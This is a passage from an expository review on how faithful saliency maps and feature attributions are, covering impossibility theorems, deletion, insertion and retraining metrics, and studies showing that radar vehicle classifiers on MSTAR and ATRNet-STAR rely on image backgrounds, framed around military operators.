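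Maps may vary less between versions of a network when most of the network stays fixed. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) used six pretrained networks to predict people's ratings of the authenticity of AI-generated images. They trained ten versions of each design and drew maps with Grad-CAM, LIME and pixel masking. Maps from different versions of one design were typically similar, while maps from different designs generally agreed only weakly, even when the designs predicted the ratings about equally well. The agreement within a design is limited evidence that the maps are stable, because only a small final part of each network was trained anew.

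Transformers can vary more between training runs. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) reports that three vision transformers trained on the same kind of data with different random seeds each fell into a different category, which it calls aligned, inverted and unexplainable. Those networks had learned to match related inputs, but the paper's classifiers also showed very different patterns from one seed to the next.

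Even the question of which classifier has the steadiest maps can depend on the method. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and compared each network's maps from an early and a late stage of training. They used 2,430 images that all three networks had classified correctly at both stages. Their measure was the area highlighted in both maps divided by the area highlighted in either:

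| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 ranks first with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 ranks first with Grad-CAM++, even though both methods are related to Grad-CAM. Elangovan and Ting argue that developers should look for designs that stay steady under several methods, rather than simply combine methods that disagree. But steadiness is a doubtful goal in itself, because a faithful map should change if a network learns to use different features late in training.

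The same applies to separately trained classifiers. The tube classifier and the bare-earth classifier could be equally accurate if every launcher in the pictures had a launch tube and stood on bare earth, but their faithful maps would differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) also distinguishes disagreement between methods on one model from disagreement between models that make the same predictions.

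A military buyer's evidence about a classifier's maps may therefore no longer hold after the supplier retrains the classifier. The new version might pass the same accuracy test but switch from relying on the tube to relying on the ground.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a related limit for correlated features. They consider three properties of a ranking of features by importance:

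- Faithful: it matches the order of importance in the model.
- Stable: it is the same for every model that training might produce.
- Complete: it puts every pair of features in order. (This is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients.)

Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if some of the models rank two correlated features one way and others rank them the opposite way. Suppose the two features are the tube and the bare earth. A complete ranking must put one of them first. If it puts the tube first, stability requires it to do so for every model, including one that relies more on the earth, and for that model the ranking isn't faithful. The same argument applies if it puts the earth first. Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof by computer.

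The proposed solution is to average the importance values over many separately trained models, at least 25 for a reversal rate below 1%, and to accept ties between equally useful features. Averaging is sensible for someone who wants to know what models of a certain kind tend to learn, but an operator needs to know about the one model that produced the label and doesn't need stability across other models. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a faithful map for that model.

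### A theorem about integrated gradients and SHAP

A different theorem does apply to a single classifier. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked what a user can infer from an attribution about how changing a feature would affect the score. Their result covers every method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP.

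Write $\Phi_j(f, \mu, x)$ for the value that a method gives to feature $j$, where $f$ is the model, $x$ the input and $\mu$ the baseline, which can be one image or a collection. A complete method has the adding-up property of integrated gradients, with the baseline score averaged if the baseline is a collection:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f,\mu,x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\, f(X)$$

Linearity concerns scores that are a sum of separate terms, one for each feature. The method must then give each feature the value it would get if its own term were the whole model:

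$$f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Phi_j(f,\mu,x) = \Phi(f_j,\mu_j,x_j)$$

The opening example is a sum of this kind, so changing the background term would not alter the vehicle's value.

Now suppose a user wants to choose between two claims about feature $j$. One claim is that the score stays level when the feature varies by up to $\delta$ in either direction. The other is that the score rises with the feature. The user sees only the attributions and applies some rule for choosing. The rule's specificity is its probability of correctly choosing "level", taken for the level model on which it does worst. Its sensitivity is its probability of correctly choosing "rising", again for the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any such rule

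$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignored the map and answered "rising" at random 70% of the time would have a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Under the theorem, no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee a better combination. The same limit applies to any pair of claims about how the score behaves near the input, such as that it is rising or that it is falling.

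The reason is easiest to see with a score that depends on one feature. Completeness and linearity then force the attribution to equal the score at the input minus the score at the baseline. That difference depends on what the score does far away at the baseline, so it needn't match what the score does nearby. Here are five possible scores for a vehicle signal $v$, with the input at $v = 1$ and the baseline at $v = 0$:

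| Score | Attribution | Slope at the input |
|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 1 | 1 |
| $\min(1, 2v)$ | 1 | 0 |
| $\min(4v, 3-2v)$ | 1 | −2 |
| $\max(1-2v, 2v-1)$ | 0 | 2 |
| 1 for every $v$ | 0 | 0 |

The top three classifiers all give the vehicle an attribution of 1, but a slightly stronger vehicle signal would raise the score in one, leave it unchanged in another and lower it in the third. An attribution of zero could come from a classifier that ignores the vehicle or from one whose score changes sharply with the vehicle signal.

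### Assumptions and experiments

The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that some of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about. A black baseline lies outside that range when the user asks about a small change to a bright pixel. The second is that the possible models include ones that combine any given behaviour near the input with straight-line behaviour further away. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this, since a ReLU network is made of straight-line pieces.

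The result is also a worst-case guarantee, so it covers every network that could exist, including many that training would probably never produce. A user might still do well on the networks developers build.

Bilodeau and colleagues answer this partly with a calculation for simple curves, in which the attribution often has the wrong sign. One example is $f(v) = av^2 - v$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the baseline value of $v$ is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability. At $v = 1$, the attribution is $0.36a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. Their signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens in roughly 31% of draws.

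They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks and computed attributions for 20 test examples. They then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the true change in the score. They tested whether the attributions could predict if raising the feature would increase the score more than lowering it, and if the score was unusually sensitive to that feature.

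SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than chance on some of the tabular datasets. Every method performed close to chance on the images.

The image result applies more directly to single pixels than to a highlighted vehicle, because the experiments treated each pixel as a feature and sampled ten per image. An operator cares about a launch tube or a stretch of ground, which covers many pixels and may affect the score far more than one pixel does. The theorem extends to groups of features, but these experiments don't show how well the methods predict the effect of changing a whole region.

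### Questions the theorem leaves open

Some other papers overstate the theorem. Caraker and colleagues write that it proves completeness and linearity can't coexist, but integrated gradients has both properties. Sarpong and Commey infer from it that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, but the theorem doesn't compare methods. It would still hold if every complete and linear method gave the same map.

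The theorem also does not rule out every use of attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient reliably shows whether the score is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in a feature. For linear models, all the common methods recover how the score responds. The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM, occlusion, RISE or guided backpropagation because they are not complete, but this does not show that they are more faithful.

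A user may also want to know what would happen if a feature went all the way to the baseline. The theorem doesn't address this, because it concerns changes that stop short of the baseline. In the opening example, integrated gradients from zero gives the vehicle 1, and removing the vehicle signal completely would lower the score by 1. The two numbers match because the score is a sum of separate terms. When parts act jointly, the numbers can differ. In the earlier example of a launch tube and a cab, SHAP gave the tube 6, but covering it lowered the score by 8.

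The difference between these questions matters to an operator. In the opening example, dimming the vehicle signal from 1 to 0.6 would not change the score, even though the vehicle's attribution is 1. Dimming the background by the same amount would lower the score by 0.2. An engineer can measure the effect of changes this size more directly by making them and running the classifier again.

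## Deletion and insertion scores

If a saliency map is faithful, removing the pixels it ranks highest should lower the class score quickly. Deletion and insertion scores use this expectation to rate the whole map numerically, and developers still use them to compare attribution methods. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) report both scores for a new method related to Grad-CAM, but concede that such tests rely on images unlike any the model has seen.

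### The area under the curve

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, introduced the forerunner of both scores. They divided each photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked the squares by attributed importance. Starting with the most important, they replaced the squares one at a time with random pixel values and ran the classifier again after each step. Their measure is the average drop in the class score:

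$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \big[S_c(x^{(0)}) - S_c(x^{(k)})\big] \Big\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, $L$ is the total number of replacements, and the angle brackets stand for an average over the test images. A larger value is better.

Samek and colleagues replaced 100 squares, or 15.7% of each image, and also replaced squares in random order for comparison. LRP, which some of them had helped invent, did best on all three collections of photographs. On one collection, plain gradient maps did worse than the random order. The classifier had been trained on a different collection, and they suggest that its gradients were unreliable on unfamiliar scenes.

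Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed the two scores that most later papers use. DARPA's explanation programme partly funded their work. The deletion score takes four steps:

1. Run the classifier on the image and record the class score.
2. Set the next batch of pixels to zero, in order of attributed importance.
3. Run the classifier again and record the new score.
4. Repeat until every pixel is zero, then compute the area under the curve of class score against the share of pixels removed.

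For the deletion score, a lower area under the curve is better. The insertion score starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order that deletion removes them, so a higher area is better. For object detectors, *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) replaces the class score with the similarity between the detector's output for the altered image and the original detection.

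Suppose the launcher score is 0.95 for the intact image, and 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 after the software has removed 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the pixels. With straight lines between the points, the area is

$$0.25\left(\frac{0.95}{2} + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 + \frac{0.05}{2}\right) = 0.30$$

Whether 0.30 is a good score depends on what a random order would get. Every order starts with the same intact image and ends with the same blank one, so only the points in between can differ. Here are two possibilities:

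| Order of removal | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the map | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Random, robust classifier | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Random, fragile classifier | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.305 |

If the classifier is robust, the map has found pixels that matter much more than average. But a fragile classifier would give a score of about 0.30 for almost any pixel order, so the score would not be evidence that the map had found important pixels.

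Petsiuk and colleagues compared four methods on ImageNet photographs with the network ResNet-50. RISE had the best deletion score at 0.108, followed by LIME at 0.122, Grad-CAM at 0.123 and occlusion at 0.142. RISE also had the best insertion score, 0.727. They did not test deleting and inserting pixels in random order, so their results rank the methods but don't show how much any of them improves on chance.

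The deletion score was a response to a flaw in many earlier evaluations, which checked whether the highlight fell inside a box that a person had drawn around the object. If a classifier recognises cars by the road beneath them, that check penalises a map for correctly highlighting the road. A deletion score could reward that map and, in principle, one that exposed the bare-earth classifier.

### Damage or lost evidence

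An image with a quarter of its pixels blacked out is unlike the images the model was trained on, so the class score may fall because of that difference rather than because the removed pixels contained evidence for the class.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks of the same design, trained on photographs altered in the same way, reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs had therefore survived, but the original network couldn't use it because it hadn't been trained on images like these.

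Damaging an image can also create false evidence. In an example from Petsiuk and colleagues, a classifier may label an oval patch of an image as a balloon when the patch is restored to a plain canvas.

This can improve a misleading map's deletion score. Suppose a map of the bare-earth classifier wrongly highlights the launch tube. Blacking out the tube leaves the earth intact but puts a hard-edged black shape in the middle of the vehicle. If that shape is strange enough to lower the classifier's score to 0.40, the map's deletion curve starts with the same favorable drop as the curve for a faithful map of the tube classifier.

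### Blurring

Petsiuk and colleagues start the insertion test from a blurred image because blurring introduces no sharp edges. They don't use blurring for deletion because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contained from its surroundings. They use a constant value instead, since the aim of deletion is "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". Using a constant value makes the damage problem worse, because a fill that confuses the classifier lowers the score regardless of what the map highlighted.

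Blurring also removes some kinds of evidence better than others. A launch tube may no longer look like a tube once it is blurred, while blurred bare earth still looks much like bare earth. Deletion by blurring could therefore leave the bare-earth classifier's score almost unchanged, so even a faithful map of that classifier would score poorly on the test.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), a test meant to remove the effect of unfamiliar images by retraining the network. The tester computes a saliency map for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images. If accuracy on the altered test images drops sharply, the saliency method has found pixels that carry information about the label.

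The test covered three collections of photographs, with up to 90% of the pixels removed and five new networks trained for each setting. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (whose results in randomisation tests are disputed) did no better than a random ranking of the pixels. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from several noisy copies of an image, did worse than a single map. Two variants of it did much better than random. One squares the maps before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

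ROAR takes a lot of computation, because it requires training separate networks for every method and every level of removal. It also tests networks other than the one that produced the maps. Hooker and colleagues argue that a large drop in accuracy is still good evidence for a map, because pixels that matter so much to a new network probably mattered to the original. A small drop is much weaker evidence against a map, as one of their examples shows.

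Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features. Only four carried information about the label, but all 16 shared a common noise signal. They tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly as they removed these features. With retraining, it did not fall until all 12 were gone. They count this as a success for ROAR, which retrains the model, and an error by the test without retraining.

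But replacing a feature can change a linear model's answer only if the model gives that feature some weight. The original model must therefore have used the uninformative features, presumably to subtract the shared noise from the other four. ROAR correctly showed which features were informative in the data, but an operator needs to know which features the model uses, and the test without retraining showed that correctly.

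Duplicate cues cause a similar problem, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. If every launcher in the training pictures has a launch tube and stands on bare earth, a network retrained with the tubes removed will use the earth instead, and its accuracy will hardly drop. ROAR would then give a poor score to a map that had correctly shown the original classifier relying on the tube.

### Less visible fillings

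Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) describe another fault in ROAR, which they call class information leakage, in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. If a map picks out a launcher's pixels precisely, removing them leaves a launcher-shaped hole, and a retrained network can learn to identify the launcher from the hole's shape. They trained a network on black-and-white masks that showed only the holes. With masks from one attribution method, it reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

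They describe the leak with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered image, then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side is the information that a retrained network can use. The first term on the right is the information in the pixel values once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the masked region. The third can cancel the second, but it drops to zero if the network can identify exactly which pixels the software replaced, which is easy when they are all filled with a single fixed colour.

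Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the replaced pixels harder to spot. Each one becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four neighbours that share a side have a weight of 1/6 each, and the four at the corners have a weight of 1/12 each. If neighbouring pixels are also missing, the software solves for all their values together.

Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. When they filled the removed pixels with a fixed colour and retrained the model, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01. With the new filling, the correlation was 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. The rankings with and without retraining also largely matched, so the researchers dropped retraining, which cut the time to test one attribution method from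 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

Another benefit of skipping the retraining is that the test uses the original classifier. But the filling relies on neighbouring pixels being similar, as they tend to be in photographs. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that this restricts ROAD to images. ROAD may suit radar images poorly, because an averaged patch surrounded by speckle could look unnaturally smooth.

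ROAR and ROAD also favour blurry maps, according to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023). *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports an example. Its method did slightly worse than Grad-CAM in the ROAR test until the researchers smoothed its maps, which brought its result close to Grad-CAM's. Smoothing adds no information about the classifier, so the improvement is not evidence that the maps became more faithful.

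### Attention masking and the breast MRI study

Vision transformers let a tester remove image patches without filling the gaps. The software blocks attention to the chosen patches, so the network computes its output from the remaining ones. This avoids unnatural colours and edges, but it works only for transformers and needs access to the network's internals. A network trained on complete images may also respond oddly when many patches are missing.

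Poolpol and colleagues compared attention masking with three kinds of filling. Their classifier sorted breast MRI scans into three groups: no lesion, benign and malignant. They removed patches in steps of 5% and calculated deletion scores on 116 test scans:

| What replaced the patches | Grad-CAM | Random order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.008 |
| White | 0.332 | 0.409 | 0.077 |
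| The scan's own lowest value | 0.323 | 0.476 | 0.153 |
| Nothing (attention masking) | 0.336 | 0.512 | 0.176 |

Grad-CAM's maps appeared almost worthless with black filling but informative with attention masking, although the maps, classifier and scans were the same. Grad-CAM's own score barely changed between the two tests. The score of the random order it was compared with did change, because black patches lowered the classifier's confidence about equally wherever they were.

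The black fill value was lower than any value in the test scans, and the white fill value was higher than any. Both scores for black are also close to one third, roughly the average confidence expected from a three-class model that no longer responds to the image. Filling patches with the scan's own lowest value, which is closer to what most people would call black, separated Grad-CAM from the random order nearly as well as attention masking did.

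Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking, which they consider the most principled form of removal. They caution that they tested only one task and one network, which classified only 57% of the scans correctly. The low accuracy doesn't undermine the comparison between fillings, since a map can be faithful to a poor classifier. The study is good evidence that a deletion score means little unless it is reported with the filling and the score for a random order.

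### How consistent the scores are

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) tested the metrics themselves, using psychologists' methods for checking whether a test gives consistent results. The US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence sponsored the study, with the usual disclaimer that its conclusions are not official policy. DAIS, a joint American and British defence research programme, presents the study as relevant to coalition decision-making. DAIS's *Inconsistency in Explanation Metrics* describes current metrics as "highly unreliable" and rates the work at readiness level 1, an early conceptual stage.

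Tomsett and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and drew maps of 10,000 test images with four attribution methods and an edge detector. They treated each image as a judge that ranks the methods, and measured how far the judges agreed:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give about 0. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. Even the highest value in any setting was only 0.48, which means the images' rankings disagreed about half as much as random ones would. Much of that agreement came from the edge detector, which consistently ranked low. Without it, the value was 0.37, and it fell to 0.13 when the software filled the gaps with random colours instead of the average colour.

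The ranking of the methods reversed when the least important pixels were removed first, a test in which a slower fall in the score is better. The edge detector was now among the best, because it ranks flat areas of colour last and replacing them with the average colour removes little that a classifier needs.

These results come from one network and one collection of tiny images, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as proof only that the metrics can be unreliable. Rong and colleagues' later results suggest that the fixed filling caused much of the disagreement between the two orders. Some disagreement may be legitimate, since a method could be good at finding irrelevant pixels but poor at ranking the important ones.

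Deletion and insertion also tend to reward different kinds of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains that deletion favours maps that sharply pick out a few important regions. Insertion favours more spread-out maps, because restoring some secondary detail helps the classifier recognise an image that starts out nearly empty. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in networks that label every pixel of a photograph. A method that hides regions one at a time did best on deletion, and a version of Grad-CAM with broader maps did best on insertion.

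The largest comparison is LATEC, by Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. It covers 17 attribution methods, 20 metrics and 7,560 combinations of method, metric, network and dataset, and its data include a collection of overhead photographs. Klein and colleagues tested whether the metrics agreed on a method's rank significantly more than random rankings would. The metrics did so in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP and two other methods related to SHAP, but in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, gradient times input and two others. These figures combine faithfulness metrics with measures of stability and simplicity. Disagreement was similar across networks and datasets, so choosing a different network would not solve the problem.

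Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics and reporting both the average rank and how much the metrics disagree. This protects against picking a single metric because it favours a preferred method, but metrics can share a fault. Expected gradients, also known as Gradient SHAP, came out best overall, yet in the watermark experiment described earlier it gave the watermark more importance in networks trained without watermarks than in networks that used the watermark as a shortcut.

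### Different definitions of faithfulness

Some of the disagreement would remain even with perfect measurements. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, cite a review that counted more than 400 metrics for explanations. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that any two of three widely used definitions of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite order.

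Two of the definitions concern a set of highlighted features $R$. Sufficiency is the drop in the score when only $R$ remains, and comprehensiveness is the drop when only $R$ is missing:

$$\mathrm{Suff} = S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with only } R), \qquad \mathrm{Comp} = S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ without } R)$$

A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. Suppose a launcher classifier uses the tube, the cab and the ground. The intact image scores 0.9. The tube and the cab can largely stand in for each other, and the ground strengthens either one. One map highlights the tube and another highlights the ground:

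| Highlighted region | Score with only this region | Sufficiency | Score without this region | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tube | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Ground | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The tube map is more faithful by sufficiency, because the tube alone supports the label better than the ground alone does. The ground map is more faithful by comprehensiveness, because the cab can replace the tube but nothing can replace the ground. Both calculations are correct. An early point on a deletion curve resembles comprehensiveness, and an early point on an insertion curve resembles sufficiency, which may be another reason the deletion and insertion scores disagree.

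The remaining definition, infidelity, tests whether the attributions predict the size of the change in the score:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^{\top} I - [S_c(x) - S_c(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

$I$ is a change subtracted from the image, $\phi$ is the list of attributions, and $\phi^{\top} I$ is the drop in the score that the attributions predict. Lower infidelity is better. Doubling every attribution in a map doesn't change the order of the pixels, so the deletion score stays the same, but the infidelity can increase greatly. A map can therefore have an excellent deletion score even if its values poorly predict how much the score will change.

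Shanklin and colleagues argue that evaluators have to justify their choice of definition by what the explanation is meant to show and how people will use it. To an operator, a highlight on the tube could mean that the tube alone is enough for the classifier to choose the label, or that the classifier would not have chosen the label without it. The display would have to indicate which meaning is intended, and the developer would have to test that claim.

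### Scores for a single map

A good average deletion score over a test set doesn't show that the one map an operator is looking at is faithful. Suppose method A scores 0.20 on 80 test images and 0.70 on the other 20, while method B scores 0.35 on all 100. Method A has the better (lower) average, 0.30, but its maps are much worse than B's on one image in five. If those 20 images show unusual vehicles or unfamiliar ground, method A fails where the operator most needs help, and its maps may look just as convincing there.

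Tomsett and colleagues found that the scores varied widely from image to image. They distinguish the fidelity of a method from the fidelity of one explanation, and point out that people who act on individual outputs usually need to know how faithful each explanation is. ROAR can't tell them, because it gives a single accuracy figure for a whole dataset.

A system could compute a deletion score for the saliency map on the screen, since deleting pixels in 20 steps takes only about 20 extra runs of the classifier. It would also need to delete pixels from the same image in several random orders, to show how easily the classifier's score drops whichever pixels are removed. If the map's order did no better than the random ones, that would be a useful warning about the map, provided the result wasn't caused by the values used to replace the deleted pixels.

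A good result would be harder to interpret. A map that highlighted the whole vehicle would probably beat a random order whether the classifier relied on the tube or the cab. Two quite different maps can also get the same score. In the breast MRI study, Grad-CAM and a gradient-weighted form of attention rollout both averaged 0.336 with attention masking, but their maps looked noticeably different for scans without a lesion.

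## What vehicle classifiers rely on and what their maps show

Deletion scores evaluate a map by its effect on one classifier, usually without independent knowledge of what that classifier relies on. Some of that knowledge exists for radar images of vehicles, because researchers have hidden the vehicle or the background in whole collections of images and counted how many labels stayed correct. The counts suggest that classifiers like the bare-earth one are common, and they can be used to check saliency maps.

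### MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR

In the late 1990s, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA released MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten vehicles, including tanks, personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. In the standard test, a classifier is trained on images taken at a downward angle of 17° and then labels images taken at 15°. Modern networks label about 99% of them correctly.

The training and test images are more alike than the change of angle suggests. Fraunhofer FHR's *Keeping an Eye on artificial Intelligence* explains that an aircraft flew over the field twice and nobody moved the vehicles in between, so a network could recognise a tank by the tree next to it. Even without trees, a network can recognise a vehicle by the ground around it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* that the height, sparseness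 and water content of grass all affect its radar echo.

ATRNet-STAR is newer and much larger. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) uses 97,375 of its images, which show 40 civilian vehicle models in five scenes and from four angles. The dataset contains no military vehicles, so findings from it apply to military targets only by analogy. The standard test uses a random 70% of the images for training and the other 30% for testing. In a harder test, the network trains on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and is tested on a factory, an urban area and woodland.

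### Recognition with the vehicle removed

Shaya trained separate ConvNeXt-Small networks on different versions of the same images. One version was the whole image. Another had a square around the vehicle set to zero, leaving only the background, and a third had everything outside that square set to zero. Each network was trained and tested on the same kind of masking, so the blank areas were not new at test time. All the squares were the same size, so they gave no information about a vehicle's size. For ATRNet-STAR, where vehicles are not always centred, Shaya also trained a network given only the position of the blank square.

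These are the average accuracies over three training runs:

| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle square only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Position of the square only | – | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Chance | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The MSTAR background figure comes from images in which a square 96 pixels across was hidden, leaving only a frame 16 pixels wide. Hiding a 64-pixel square instead raised the accuracy only to 74.9%, so the useful information is spread through the background rather than concentrated right beside the vehicle. A small network that Shaya trained from scratch still scored 39.9% with a frame 8 pixels wide.

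Part of what the frame contains may come from the vehicle. When the radar looks down at 15°, a vehicle 3 metres tall casts a shadow about 11 metres long, and the end of the shadow may extend beyond the square. The shadow probably explains little of the result, though, since the larger square must have hidden more of it and accuracy hardly fell. Pulses can also bounce between the vehicle and the ground before they return, which puts echoes from the vehicle into the background.

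Another possible explanation for the 63.3% is the random division of ATRNet-STAR into training and test sets. Shaya notes that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates. A random division puts one of them in the training set and another in the test set, so a network could score well by memorising the patch of ground where each vehicle stood. That would be a fault in the test, but a network trained on whole images could learn the same shortcut.

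A network trained on whole images can use the vehicle, the background or both, because either one is enough for a high score on familiar scenes. Training a network on backgrounds alone shows that the background can be enough. To find out whether an ordinary classifier relies on the background, researchers have to change the images they give it after training.

### New scenes

The test on new scenes changes the background for every network, so it comes closer to showing whether a network uses the background. The background-only network correctly classified 75.6% of held-out images from its training scenes but 6.9% of images from new ones, so what it had learned about the ground did not transfer. The network that saw only the vehicle square beat the one that saw whole images by 8 points and was ahead in all three new scenes. This suggests that the whole-image network was using the background,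 since removing it should not have helped otherwise.

The eight-point figure may well understate how much the background matters, because the square was 80 pixels across and the box around a typical vehicle was 45 by 45, so about two-thirds of the "vehicle" square was ground. But the distant background can't be the main cause of the failure, because the vehicle-square network's accuracy also fell, from 94.7% on its training scenes to 30.8% on the new ones. The experiment does not separate the effect of the ground inside the square from changes in the vehicles' own echoes.

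Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a foundation model, meaning a large network trained on broad data so that others can adapt it. SARATR-X had learned from about 180,000 radar images by filling in hidden patches, while ConvNeXt had learned from photographs. The two were about equal on whole images. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, 4 to 6 points more than ConvNeXt, even though one might expect a model trained on radar images to learn more about vehicles' appearance.

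Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies on the background more than ConvNeXt does. The figures support a narrower claim, that SARATR-X does better than ConvNeXt when given only the background. On new scenes, where relying on the background should hurt performance, removing it helped SARATR-X by 9.3 points and ConvNeXt by 8.0, a small difference. Shaya also tested only one foundation model, adapted in one way, and had to enlarge the images to fit it.

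### Hiding regions from a trained network

In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* (2020), Belloni, Aouf and colleagues tested a classifier based on AlexNet, an early network design for photographs. The classifier labelled 98% of the MSTAR test images correctly. The team used an existing set of outlines to divide each image into vehicle, shadow and background. They then blacked out each region and each combination of regions, and ran the classifier on the altered images without retraining it.

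The results for all ten types, and for three types that behaved very differently, were:

| Regions left visible | All types | 2S1 howitzer | ZIL truck | ZSU anti-aircraft gun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98% | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| Background and shadow | 27% | 5% | 97% | 4% |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33% | 4% | 34% | 99% |
| Vehicle and background | 65% | 97% | 74% | 72% |
| Vehicle only | 34% | 3% | 36% | 99% |
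| Shadow only | 16% | 1% | 48% | 4% |
| Background only | 23% | 8% | 97% | 4% |

Hiding the background reduced the network's accuracy almost as much as hiding the vehicle. For the 2S1, hiding either one left the network with almost no correct labels.

The truck's column may not show that the network recognised the ZIL by its surroundings. Belloni and colleagues suggest that the network may choose "ZIL" whenever it is unsure. A network that called every damaged image a ZIL would score 100% on the truck, 0% on everything else and 10% overall. The network may likewise default to "ZSU" when most of the image is black. Counting how often it gave each of these labels to the other nine vehicles would settle the question.

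The averages have a similar weakness, because a mostly black image is unlike anything in the training set. Shaya's network, which was trained on vehicles against a black surround, scored 98.5% from the vehicle alone, while Belloni and colleagues' network, trained without one, scored 34%. So the vehicle contains nearly all the information needed, but the second network failed to use it, perhaps because it depended on the background or because the blackness disrupted its classification. The shadow figures suggest that disruption plays some part, because blacking out the shadows lowered the score by 33 points even though they were already dark.

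Swapping one natural background for another is a gentler change than masking it in black. Shaya writes that Geng and colleagues (2023) report that accuracy on MSTAR falls to 50–60% when the test images receive different backgrounds. The networks differ, so the comparison with 33% is loose. Still, some of the drop under black masking plausibly came from the damage masking does to the image, and a good part of it from a real dependence on the ground.

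### Dividing the credit among three regions

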